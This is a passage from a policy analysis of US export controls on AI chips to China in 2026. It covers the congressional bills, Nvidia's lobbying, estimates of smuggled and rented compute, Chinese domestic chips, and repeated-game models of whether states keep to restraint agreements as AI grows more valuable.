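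A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, was holding up tighter controls. Bessent said Treasury and the State Department were among those that had asked for them, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Trump defended Lutnick on the day BIS released the rule, two days before arriving in Shenzhen for a summit with Xi. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters, as quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

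Bessent had not always favoured strict controls. In July 2025, he described the H20 restriction as a negotiating chip. James Chen, a professor of diplomacy in Taiwan, told CNA that the dispute looked more like an internal power struggle than part of a wider confrontation with China. Bessent may have changed his mind about the risks, or he may have wanted to distance himself from Commerce once its handling of Megaspeed became embarrassing.

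Lutnick's reluctance also has several possible explanations. Trump's explanation was that he wanted to protect relations with China. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced him, though the inquiry itself is not evidence that they did. Lutnick had also argued in 2025 for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which gave him a policy reason to oppose new limits.

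Commerce was able to delay controls that other departments wanted, and the White House could get around the delay by having someone else write the rule. But Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security still handles the licence applications, so a reluctant Commerce Department could press for generous approvals under a rule it did not want.

### What the three bills would do

Eastland describes the main provisions of the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. The detail about Congress blocking licences comes from The Business Times.

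| Bill | What it would do | What was already in place |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, let Congress block licences for other advanced chips, and limit Chinese companies' remote access | BIS already barred Blackwell sales to China, and its November rule covered remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Nvidia had announced tracking software for some foreign customers |
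| MATCH Act | Start talks with allies on chipmaking equipment, then extend American controls to foreign toolmakers | The United States had its own equipment controls and had negotiated others with Japan and the Netherlands |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop few sales that BIS currently allows, because it leaves the H200 legal and Blackwells are already banned. Its main effect would be to prevent the president from lifting the Blackwell ban without Congress. BIS relaxed the H200 rule in January 2026 without a vote in Congress, but only another act of Congress could repeal a statutory ban early. Congress's power to block other licences may be weaker. The Business Times compares it to the procedure for arms sales, under which Congress must pass a resolution that the president can veto. If the chip version works the same way, opponents of a sale would usually need two-thirds of both chambers.

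Reports differ on how long the Blackwell ban would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated bill would make it permanent. Eastland, writing after Scott's approval on 3 December, said it would last at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues were describing one of several drafts, so negotiators may have shortened the ban. Alternatively, the bill may set a minimum period after which officials can revise the ban. Eastland's account is the better guide for now because it is later and covers the version that leaders had cleared, though Congress had neither released nor passed the final defence bill when she wrote.

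The ban's length matters because Trump said during the week of the Shenzhen summit that the United States might let China buy Blackwells in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced chips. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would expire in June 2028, several months before the earliest date he had in mind. It would stop him from allowing sales sooner, for example in return for a trade concession, but would not affect his stated plan. A permanent ban would block the planned sales too and bind his successor.

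Under a statute, an administration that tired of the controls could no longer loosen them openly, but it might leave the ban in place and investigate fewer smugglers, roughly as happened with Iraqi oil. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement would make this harder to hide if someone outside the Commerce Department could see the data.

### Why Nvidia could not repeat its success of 2025

In December 2025, Nvidia and the White House had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill in the last stage of negotiations. They had a similar opportunity in 2026. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*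 reports that Democrats had blocked debate in the Senate eight days earlier, partly over the war with Iran. Leaders of the two chambers had to settle a final text, which is usually when an administration asks for changes.

Nvidia and AMD were already lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the text's chip provisions, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The bills still reached the final package with minimal changes. The clearest concession was the softer rule on servicing ASML's machines in China.

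The scandal disrupted Nvidia's previously successful approach, which had relied mainly on Huang's access to Trump. In November, Trump used his influence to get Huang his job back. Huang then spent the final days of the negotiations answering questions from congressional committees. Scott approved the chip bills shortly before opening a hearing at which Banks asked Huang about his lobbying against the GAIN AI Act.

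Republican leaders had also become less willing to protect the company. Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for restrictions, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, so Republicans who wanted to set the terms themselves had to act before Democrats took control in January.

Even a sympathetic president would have found the bills hard to stop. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted its military spending and money for the Iran war. Trump had also repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwells, so to oppose the AI OVERWATCH Act he would have had to argue that he should remain free to change his mind.

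Nvidia had weakened its own case against tracking. An industry group it belonged to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits. Nvidia may have meant to show that legislation was unnecessary, but the announcement also suggested that companies could comply with the Chip Security Act.

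### How much of the tightening did the scandal cause?

The scandal probably explains the timing of the data-centre rule better than its content. BIS published the 132-page rule 18 days after the New York Times report, and officials are unlikely to have written it from scratch in that time. Bessent's complaint also implies that other departments had been asking for restrictions before the scandal. The embarrassment over Megaspeed helped those departments overcome Commerce's resistance.

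A different explanation is that Congress had supported controls throughout and only the executive had wavered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42–2 vote in January 2026 and the inclusion of the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate bill more than three months before the scandal both support this. But committee votes are a poor predictor of whether party leaders will oppose a president. Leaders had dropped the GAIN AI Act the year before, and most Republicans stayed quiet when Trump approved the H200. They became more willing to act in November, but the scandal and the elections came within five days of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

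Nvidia may also have resisted less because it had little left to lose in China. Beijing was already holding back imports of the H200, and licensed Hopper chips brought in only 2% of Nvidia's revenue. This can only partly explain why the company stopped shipping them, because those sales had risen from under $0.9 billion to $2.4 billion in a single quarter. Kress gave no reason for the halt. One market strategist told Agence France-Presse that Nvidia seemed to want to reassure regulators, CBS News reported. The timing fits, since Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the same day. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the committee's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to "navigate those waters very carefully".

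Low direct sales cannot explain why the government acted, though. They also exclude the larger business of selling to data centres with Chinese tenants, which Jefferies expected the November rule to damage. Nvidia had reason to resist even if it could sell most of those chips elsewhere, and its lobbying in September suggests that it still cared about the outcome.

The scandal and the existing support in Congress together best explain the tightening. Officials and lawmakers would have had little ready to adopt in November without the bills and the demands from other departments. Even with those in place, Nvidia might well have got the provisions removed at the last stage, as it had in 2025, if there had been no scandal. The company's small licensed sales made the loss easier to accept but were probably not decisive.

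Governments can therefore tighten enforcement again after relaxing it. Washington also restored its sanctions on Russian oil in June 2026, when supplies improved, but loosened them again in October. The renewed chip controls depended on an espionage allegation, an election and a defence bill all coming within a few weeks, so they are weak evidence that governments usually restore controls they have relaxed.

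Two deadlines in early 2027 would test the tighter controls. The trade truce with China was due to expire on 10 January, and data centres had until 17 February to obtain licences. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the data-centre rule, and an analyst quoted by CNA called the MATCH Act "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. If China again withheld rare earths, the administration would face the same pressure that led it to allow H20 sales in 2025. A legal ban on selling Blackwells to China would stop it from offering them in exchange, but it could still offer H200s and generous licences for rented chips.

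## Do evasion and Chinese chips make the controls seem pointless?

Smuggling, rented compute and Chinese-made chips have all weakened the American controls without making them pointless. Chinese buyers still pay well above the normal price for restricted Nvidia hardware, which they would have no reason to do if they could get enough of it. But enforcement depends on what officials believe, and evidence of evasion has persuaded some of them to relax the controls and others to tighten them.

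### How leaks weaken commitment

A state pays to enforce a restriction whether or not the restriction works. Suppose complete denial would be worth *B* to the state, enforcement costs *C*, and the state believes it achieves a share *p* of complete denial. Enforcement is then worthwhile only while *pB* > *C*. If complete denial is worth $10 billion and enforcement costs $2 billion, the state should give up once it believes it is achieving less than a fifth of complete denial. Officials who believe *p* is near zero can decide that the restriction is futile even if they still think it right in principle.

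*p* depends on how much the state's restraint reduces the target's supply, not on how many chips get through. If a target wants 100,000 chips and smugglers bring in 40,000, the control still denies it 60,000. But if a rival supplier would sell the target all 100,000, the control achieves nothing, even if none of the enforcing state's chips leak. Scott Bessent defended the Russian oil waivers on similar grounds, arguing that China would have bought the oil anyway.

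Leaks also help companies that want to sell, because they can argue that Chinese customers already have the chips and the only open question is who gets paid for them. An official who once backed the control can accept this argument without admitting a mistake, by saying that circumstances have changed.

Good enforcement can make a control look less effective, because it exposes smuggling that has already taken place. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measured smuggling in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Its simulation gave a median of 240,000 for 2025. After American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro over some $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, the median rose to 312,000.

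### Fewer suppliers, larger defections

Many countries export crude oil, and refiners can often replace one grade with a similar one. An embargo therefore needs a large coalition, and countries outside it can buy much of the oil that members refuse, as India and China did with Russia's.

Advanced chips depend on so few companies that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together control most of the supply. But if one of them dropped its controls, the others could not easily make up for it, and the damage would depend on what that country sells. If Washington allowed sales of finished Blackwell chips, China would not need to make an equivalent. If the Netherlands alone sold its best lithography machines, Chinese manufacturers could make better processors but would still lack high-bandwidth memory.

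Memory is the key bottleneck in Huawei's chip production, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Two of the three companies that make most of this memory are South Korean. If South Korea stopped enforcing the restrictions, it could relieve Huawei's worst shortage, whereas a small country that broke an oil embargo could add only as much trade as its ports and refineries could handle.

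### How much compute has China obtained?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up the compute available to Chinese companies from every source. Most of its ranges are given at 90% confidence.

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
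| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Smuggling and renting account for about half of the total. Renting was generally lawful when ChinaTalk made its count, so most of that half reflects a gap in the rules rather than evasion. A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He considered his method the less precise of the two, and both estimates are uncertain enough that the match could be luck.

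Other estimates of smuggling are similar but no more certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, which would be 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, though its range for that share was 1% to 40%. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

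The main unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations, many of them unproven in court, cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade. If the true rate is near 80%, most large schemes are already known, but if it is near 10%, China may have obtained more compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

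Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. But countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and the comparison covers only one route.

Estimates of rented compute vary even more, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper bound of 9 million H100-equivalents, roughly all the commercial supply left after American AI developers took their share. The lower bound of 670,000 came from known deals, and King thought the true figure was probably near the lower end. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes one such deal, which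 gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud provider for $1.2 billion.

ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centres for large-scale training, because of communication delays. But Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. If so, the rented compute is more useful than ChinaTalk supposed, and the November 2026 rule on remote access could set China back more than a crackdown on smuggling would.

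### Traces of banned chips in Chinese models

On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published evidence that Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. The group had examined the developers' model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds.

Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers. Their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores generated them, and Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 cores while its Blackwells have 148 or 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern. The researchers generated the starting numbers that each type of chip would have produced and looked for a match in the published weights. The match disappeared when they changed the number of cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese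 AI models were trained using*.

Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwells, and earlier models from the same companies matched Hoppers. Barik, in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*, reports that the method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. This strongly supports the chip identifications but doesn't show how the companies got the chips. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, notes that Chinese companies rent compute in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwells. A developer could also have created the starting numbers on one type of chip and trained the model on another, though the researchers thought this less likely.

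The group estimated that training these models took about 12,000 Blackwells, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. It had little confidence in the figure, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, 12,000 Blackwells would be about 1% of ChinaTalk's total for China.

If that is right, a control could stop nearly all restricted chips and still not prevent Chinese companies from training strong models. The estimate comes to about 2,400 chips for each of five training runs. Tan, by contrast, writes that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Chinese developers may need much less compute than Tan assumed, or Unemployment Labs may have undercounted. The harm from a small leak depends on which of them is closer to the truth.

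### How far can Chinese chips replace Nvidia's?

The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon would take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The foreign share would fall to 21%, from 34% a year earlier. IDC estimated that Nvidia alone supplied 34% of AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's projection, although the two firms measured different things over different periods.

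Market share is a poor guide to whether China can do without Nvidia. Suppose Chinese companies can buy 50 units of compute from Chinese suppliers and 50 from American ones. If the American supply falls to 12 and Chinese output does not change, the Chinese share rises from 50% to about 81%, but buyers have 38% less compute. A share that high could therefore reflect better Chinese chips or effective restrictions on foreign ones. Beijing's own import limits also raise the Chinese share.

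The gap is much larger in performance and output. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

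Chinese chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concluded that Chinese developers probably use domestic chips often for running models but rarely for the main training of large ones. One exception is the image model GLM-Image, which its developer, Z.ai, says it trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

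Even limited substitution of Chinese chips for American ones can change how both governments see the controls. In a South China Morning Post article republished by The Korea Times, Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology, said that progress in domestic chipmaking had probably made Beijing more comfortable with the existing American restrictions. Beijing had raised them regularly with President Biden, but neither side's published account of the September 2026 summit mentioned them. American officials could take that silence as a sign that the controls no longer hurt China. But the United States also gives up less by keeping the controls, because China offers less in return for their removal.

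### When the buyer refuses

Beijing has kept out about 600,000 H200s that Washington was willing to let China have. An H200 does roughly as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong hold nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and that they wanted companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese chips for running models. By May 2026, the US government had cleared more than four times that many AI chips for sale to China, including some made by AMD.

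A seller has less to gain from looser rules if the buyer's government will block most of the sales. Suppose a relaxation would bring Nvidia $4 billion in profit if China let in every chip offered. If China lets in one in five, the gain is $800 million and the US government's tariff income falls by the same proportion, so both have less reason to push for the change. Washington also gives up little by keeping a ban that Beijing partly enforces. Oil sanctions seldom work this way, because a country that depends on oil exports usually wants to sell as much as it can, although for several years Iraq refused the UN's terms for selling oil.

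But refusing a chip can also lead to a better offer, as when China turned away the H20 and Washington then offered the H200. Beijing could gain from refusing again if it expected Washington to offer Blackwells next.

Beijing's refusal has not ended Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's products. CNA reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, around three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the American rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The refusal reduces Nvidia's incentive to press for H200 licences, but smugglers and companies that can design a chip just within the limits can still make plenty of money.

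### Why fixed thresholds wear out

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Their data covered only 2012 to 2023, so the current pace could be outside that interval.

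The November 2026 rule on remote access has a threshold of about 750 H100s. If the compute needed for a given task keeps halving every eight months, then in two years a cluster of that size could do work that takes 6,000 H100s today. The figure would be about 2,500 if the halving time were 14 months, and about 21,000 if it were five. BIS could lower the threshold, but it would then have to check many more data centres and would annoy more of the governments that host them.

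American developers can use the better algorithms too, so a control may preserve a lead even though it cannot keep a capability out of reach permanently. Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of their American rivals' compute and equally good algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, they could match today's American models in about 27 months, but American developers would have better models by then. The delay would be about 17 months at the fast end of the range of halving times and nearly four years at the slow end.

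An official who wanted to deny China a particular capability, such as help with designing weapons, would see the controls as failing after 27 months, while one who only wanted to keep American companies ahead could still call them a success. The Biden and Trump administrations have given both kinds of reason for the controls, so the same progress in China can convince some supporters that enforcement is futile without changing the minds of others.

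A limit on each chip's performance weakens in another way. If BIS kept the limit at the H200's level, Chinese buyers would fall further behind with every new Nvidia generation. But the H200 would come to look old and harmless, which would make it easier to argue for raising the limit. Trump and Bessent have already reasoned this way about Blackwells. A series of such increases could loosen the controls a good deal without any announced change in policy.

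### Have the controls failed, or do they need tightening?

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI. King projected that in 2026 China would own less than 5% as much compute as the United States. People who want to abandon the controls can point to strong Chinese models, large leaks and a growing domestic chip industry, but these don't show what China would have had without the controls.

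The controls probably explain only part of that gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Beijing also reduced the total by refusing the H200s, and removing the limits on those chips might change little while it keeps them out. But Chinese companies would probably rent many more Blackwells if they could do so freely.

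Supporters of tighter controls see evasion as proof that the existing controls constrain China. Prices support this view. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer gets only half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money. A leaky control works somewhat like a tax, much as the discount on Russian oil reduces Moscow's income without stopping its exports. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also argues for keeping the controls, because Huawei cannot catch Nvidia.

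But a stricter control may not be worth its drawbacks, even when the existing one constrains its targets. Tan describes several drawbacks of controlling remote access. China, which makes 93% of the world's magnets, could retaliate by restricting exports of them. American intelligence agencies might lose sight of what Chinese developers do on American cloud services. Data centres in South-East Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid checking their customers, though Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

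Each side also risks treating any result as support for its view. Critics can say the controls failed if Chinese models are good, and that China was no threat if they are poor. Supporters can take few leaks as a sign of success and many leaks as a reason for more enforcement. Resale prices are harder to explain away. If prices for restricted chips fell towards the normal level while Chinese companies were still expanding, the controls would be losing their effect, because either smugglers were meeting the demand or Chinese chips had become good enough substitutes.

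In 2025, the progress of Huawei and of Chinese AI models helped convince White House officials that it was better to sell chips to China, whereas reports of smuggling and renting in late 2026 led to new American restrictions. Other things changed between the two years, including the espionage scandal, but the different reactions make sense. Officials can hope to stop smuggling and renting with another rule, but they cannot remove a rival's ability to make its own chips. China's replacement of American chips with its own is therefore the greater long-term threat to officials' commitment to the controls. It still looks several years away for training large models, but it has already begun for running them.

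## Does restraint become harder to sustain as AI grows more valuable?

As AI becomes more valuable, cheating on controls becomes more tempting, but the cooperation that cheating would forfeit also becomes more valuable. If the rewards for cheating and complying grow at the same rate and the growth lasts, restraint becomes easier to sustain. It becomes harder if the growth is temporary, if the reward for cheating grows faster, or if cheating could win a permanent advantage.

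### A game in which the stakes grow

Economists analyse this kind of problem as a repeated game, in which the same players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. For example, two states might agree to restrict chip sales. Each gets a payoff of *c* in a year when both comply. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets *d* that year. The other state then abandons the agreement, and each gets only *p* a year from the following year. The short-run payoff from cheating is the highest and the payoff after a breakdown is the lowest, so *d* > *c* > *p*.

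Each state also cares less about later years, valuing a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, where δ is between 0 and 1. If all three payoffs grow at a rate *g*, next year's payoff counts for δ(1 + *g*) times as much as this year's. We assume that this number, *w*, is below 1, because otherwise the total value of future payoffs would be infinite.

A state that always complies gets *c* + *wc* + *w*²*c* + …, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *w*). A state that cheats gets *d* now and the growing *p* in every later year, which adds up to *d* + *wp*/(1 − *w*). Complying is at least as good when

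*c*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *d* + *wp*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

δ(1 + *g*) ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*)

If a sudden jump in AI's value raised all three payoffs tenfold, the right-hand side would not change, and neither would the states' decisions. Expected growth is on the left-hand side, where it has the same effect as patience.

If *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *p* = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Without growth, a state with a δ of 0.45 is below the threshold, and cheating is worth more to it (5.82) than complying (5.45). If payoffs grow by 20% a year, *w* rises to 0.54. Complying is then worth 6.52 and cheating 6.17, so the same state keeps the agreement.

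### Booms and slumps

Growth helps sustain restraint only because it makes future payoffs larger than present ones, so a temporary boom, which makes present payoffs larger, has the opposite effect. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.6 and there is no long-term growth. In a normal year, a state that cheats gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later year. Those later losses are worth 3 today, so the state complies. If all payoffs double for one year only, the immediate gain rises to 4 while the later losses are still worth 3, so the state cheats.

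Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied this problem in cartels that keep prices high only by threatening a price war. A firm gains more from undercutting the others when demand is high, but the price war that follows would cost it profits at average demand. Rotemberg and Saloner found that a cartel can survive a boom by lowering its price until demand falls, because the lower price reduces the reward for cheating.

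The 1984 working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, used evidence from American industry to dispute many economists' belief that price wars broke out in recessions. Railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s had price wars when demand was high, and cement prices tended to fall when the economy was doing well.

The on-and-off US waivers for Russian oil in 2026 loosely fit this pattern, although the US issued them to lower fuel prices, not because it feared another enforcer would cheat first.

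Rotemberg and Saloner assumed that high demand today does not help predict demand tomorrow. Haltiwanger and Harrington's *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (1991) instead lets expected demand rise and fall with the business cycle. In this model, the gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to cooperate in recessions, because a price war would cost them little when profits are falling anyway. In the example, a state with a δ of 0.6 complies when payoffs are steady. If payoffs shrink by 20% a year, *w* falls to 0.48, just below the threshold, and the state cheats.

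*Collusion Over the Business Cycle* reconciles the earlier results and points out that short booms can also occur within longer periods of growth. An AI agreement could therefore benefit from ten years of growth and still come under strain during a one-year boom within that period.

Compliance also depends on when states expect growth to end. The state with a δ of 0.45 complies only because of 20% growth. If both states know that growth will stop in ten years, they know the agreement will collapse then. In the last year of growth, neither has anything to lose by cheating, so both cheat. That leaves neither with anything to lose in the year before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the present, so the agreement never starts. Uncertainty about when growth will end makes this problem less severe, and it doesn't arise for states patient enough to comply without growth.

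### When the payoffs grow at different rates

The result also depends on all three payoffs growing together. If the payoff from cheating rises to 9 while the others stay at 3 and 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 6/8, or 0.75. A state with a δ of 0.6, which would have complied before, would now comply only if it expected all its payoffs to grow by at least 25% a year from then on.

The Netherlands could find its export controls harder to sustain as AI grows more valuable. China cannot make the most advanced lithography machines, so it should be willing to pay more for them, while the security benefit the Dutch government gets from the controls might change little. Nvidia, by contrast, has less to gain from selling to China when demand elsewhere is strong.

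Complying could also become less valuable as China develops its own chips. If *c* fell to 1.5, the threshold would be 0.875, even if the reward for cheating had not grown.

A breakdown in cooperation might also hurt the participants less. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* examines firms that cannot produce enough to meet demand. In a growing market, these firms do better even after cooperation fails, so they may have less to lose by cheating. If *p* rose from 1 to 2.5 in the example, the threshold would rise to 0.8. Chip companies with long order books are in a similar position, since they would still have plenty of customers if the controls collapsed.

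Growth can also attract new competitors. *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008) describes how the prospect of a newcomer can completely undermine cooperation among existing firms, which may prefer to cheat and accept a price war early because this delays the newcomer's arrival. American officials made a similar argument in 2025, saying that selling Nvidia's chips to China would hold back Huawei. However, Beijing supports Huawei for security as well as profit, so American competition might delay it less than it would an ordinary company.

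### Cheating to win a lasting lead

In the model so far, a state that cheats always faces retaliation. Suppose instead that cheating gives it some chance, *q*, of a lead so large that retaliation no longer matters. Let *w* be 0.6 and the lead be worth 30 in today's terms.

Complying is worth 3/0.4, or 7.5. A state that cheats and fails to win the lead gets 5 now and 1.5 from the later breakdown, for a total of 6.5. If it wins the lead, it gets 5 + 30 = 35. The expected value of cheating is 6.5 + 28.5*q*, which exceeds 7.5 once *q* is above 1/28.5, or about 3.5%. A state that would otherwise have complied will therefore cheat even with a 96% chance of failing to win the lead.

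A prize of 30 is equivalent to receiving 20 every year from next year on. The table shows how the result changes if the lead is shorter or less valuable. Once a temporary lead ends, the winner gets the breakdown payoff of 1 a year.

| What the winner gets | Value today | Chance of winning above which the state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year, permanently | 30 | 3.5% |
| 20 for one year | 12.9 | 8.8% |
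| 5 for one year | 3.9 | 42% |

Even a one-year lead is dangerous if the winner can do a great deal with it, but a modest lead that rivals soon erase is much less dangerous.

Patience helps less here than in the basic game, because a patient state also values a permanent lead more. If the winner gets 20 a year, increasing *w* from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the critical chance from 3.5% to 9.4%. The critical chance never exceeds about 10.5%, however patient the state is. Growth affects the decision only through *w*, so the same limit applies to it.

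Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reached a more hopeful result for an agreement between rival powers. They proposed fitting AI chips with a secure processor that lets each side check how the other uses them. In their model, cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, losing is worth nothing, and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating then makes sense only for a state with at least a 74% chance of winning. They thought a state was unlikely to have such high odds if inspectors could detect violations quickly.

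They acknowledged that their result depends heavily on the size of the prize. The critical chance falls to 56% if winning is worth 2, and to 11% if winning is worth 10, the top of the range they considered for states that want as many resources as possible.

Most of the difference from the 3.5% above comes from the payoff to a cheater that fails. It gets nothing in Aarne and Petrie's model but 6.5 in the repeated game, nearly as much as it would have got by complying. A government's decision could therefore depend on how bad it expects a failed race to be.

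The prospect of a lasting lead in AI is mainly a reason to cheat on mutual-restraint agreements, which a state breaks by secretly building more powerful AI. Cheating on a denial regime means selling what the regime is meant to withhold. If the Netherlands sold its best chipmaking machines to China, it would earn money but would not take the lead in AI. Its temptation to sell would depend on the size of the sale and how long the boom seemed likely to last.

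### How fast is AI's commercial value growing?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 before a planned stock-market listing. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025.

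Anthropic's revenue also covered a larger share of its computing costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure costs equaled 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $693 million, but these figures are evidence that businesses find AI useful enough to pay for and that the growth reflects more than investors' hopes.

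One company's revenue can exaggerate an industry's growth, because some of its customers may have come from competitors. Nvidia sells to most of the industry, so its sales are a broader measure. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% in a year. Sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71%, while sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses nearly tripled, according to Tom's Hardware. But these sales measure what companies are spending on AI, which could turn out to be more than they get back.

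Companies have signed contracts that make sense only if the growth continues for years. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of computing agreements in Anthropic's filing. The company cannot cancel about 70% of them, even if it doesn't need the capacity. According to The Indian Express, The New York Times put the total at up to $807 billion over ten years by including agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. Nvidia expected $203 billion of its own supply commitments to fall due in its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027.

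Investors were less certain. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in AI shares as investors questioned whether spending on data centres would pay off quickly enough. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth rate could decline. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that growth had already slowed in the third quarter, though he thought it was probably picking up again.

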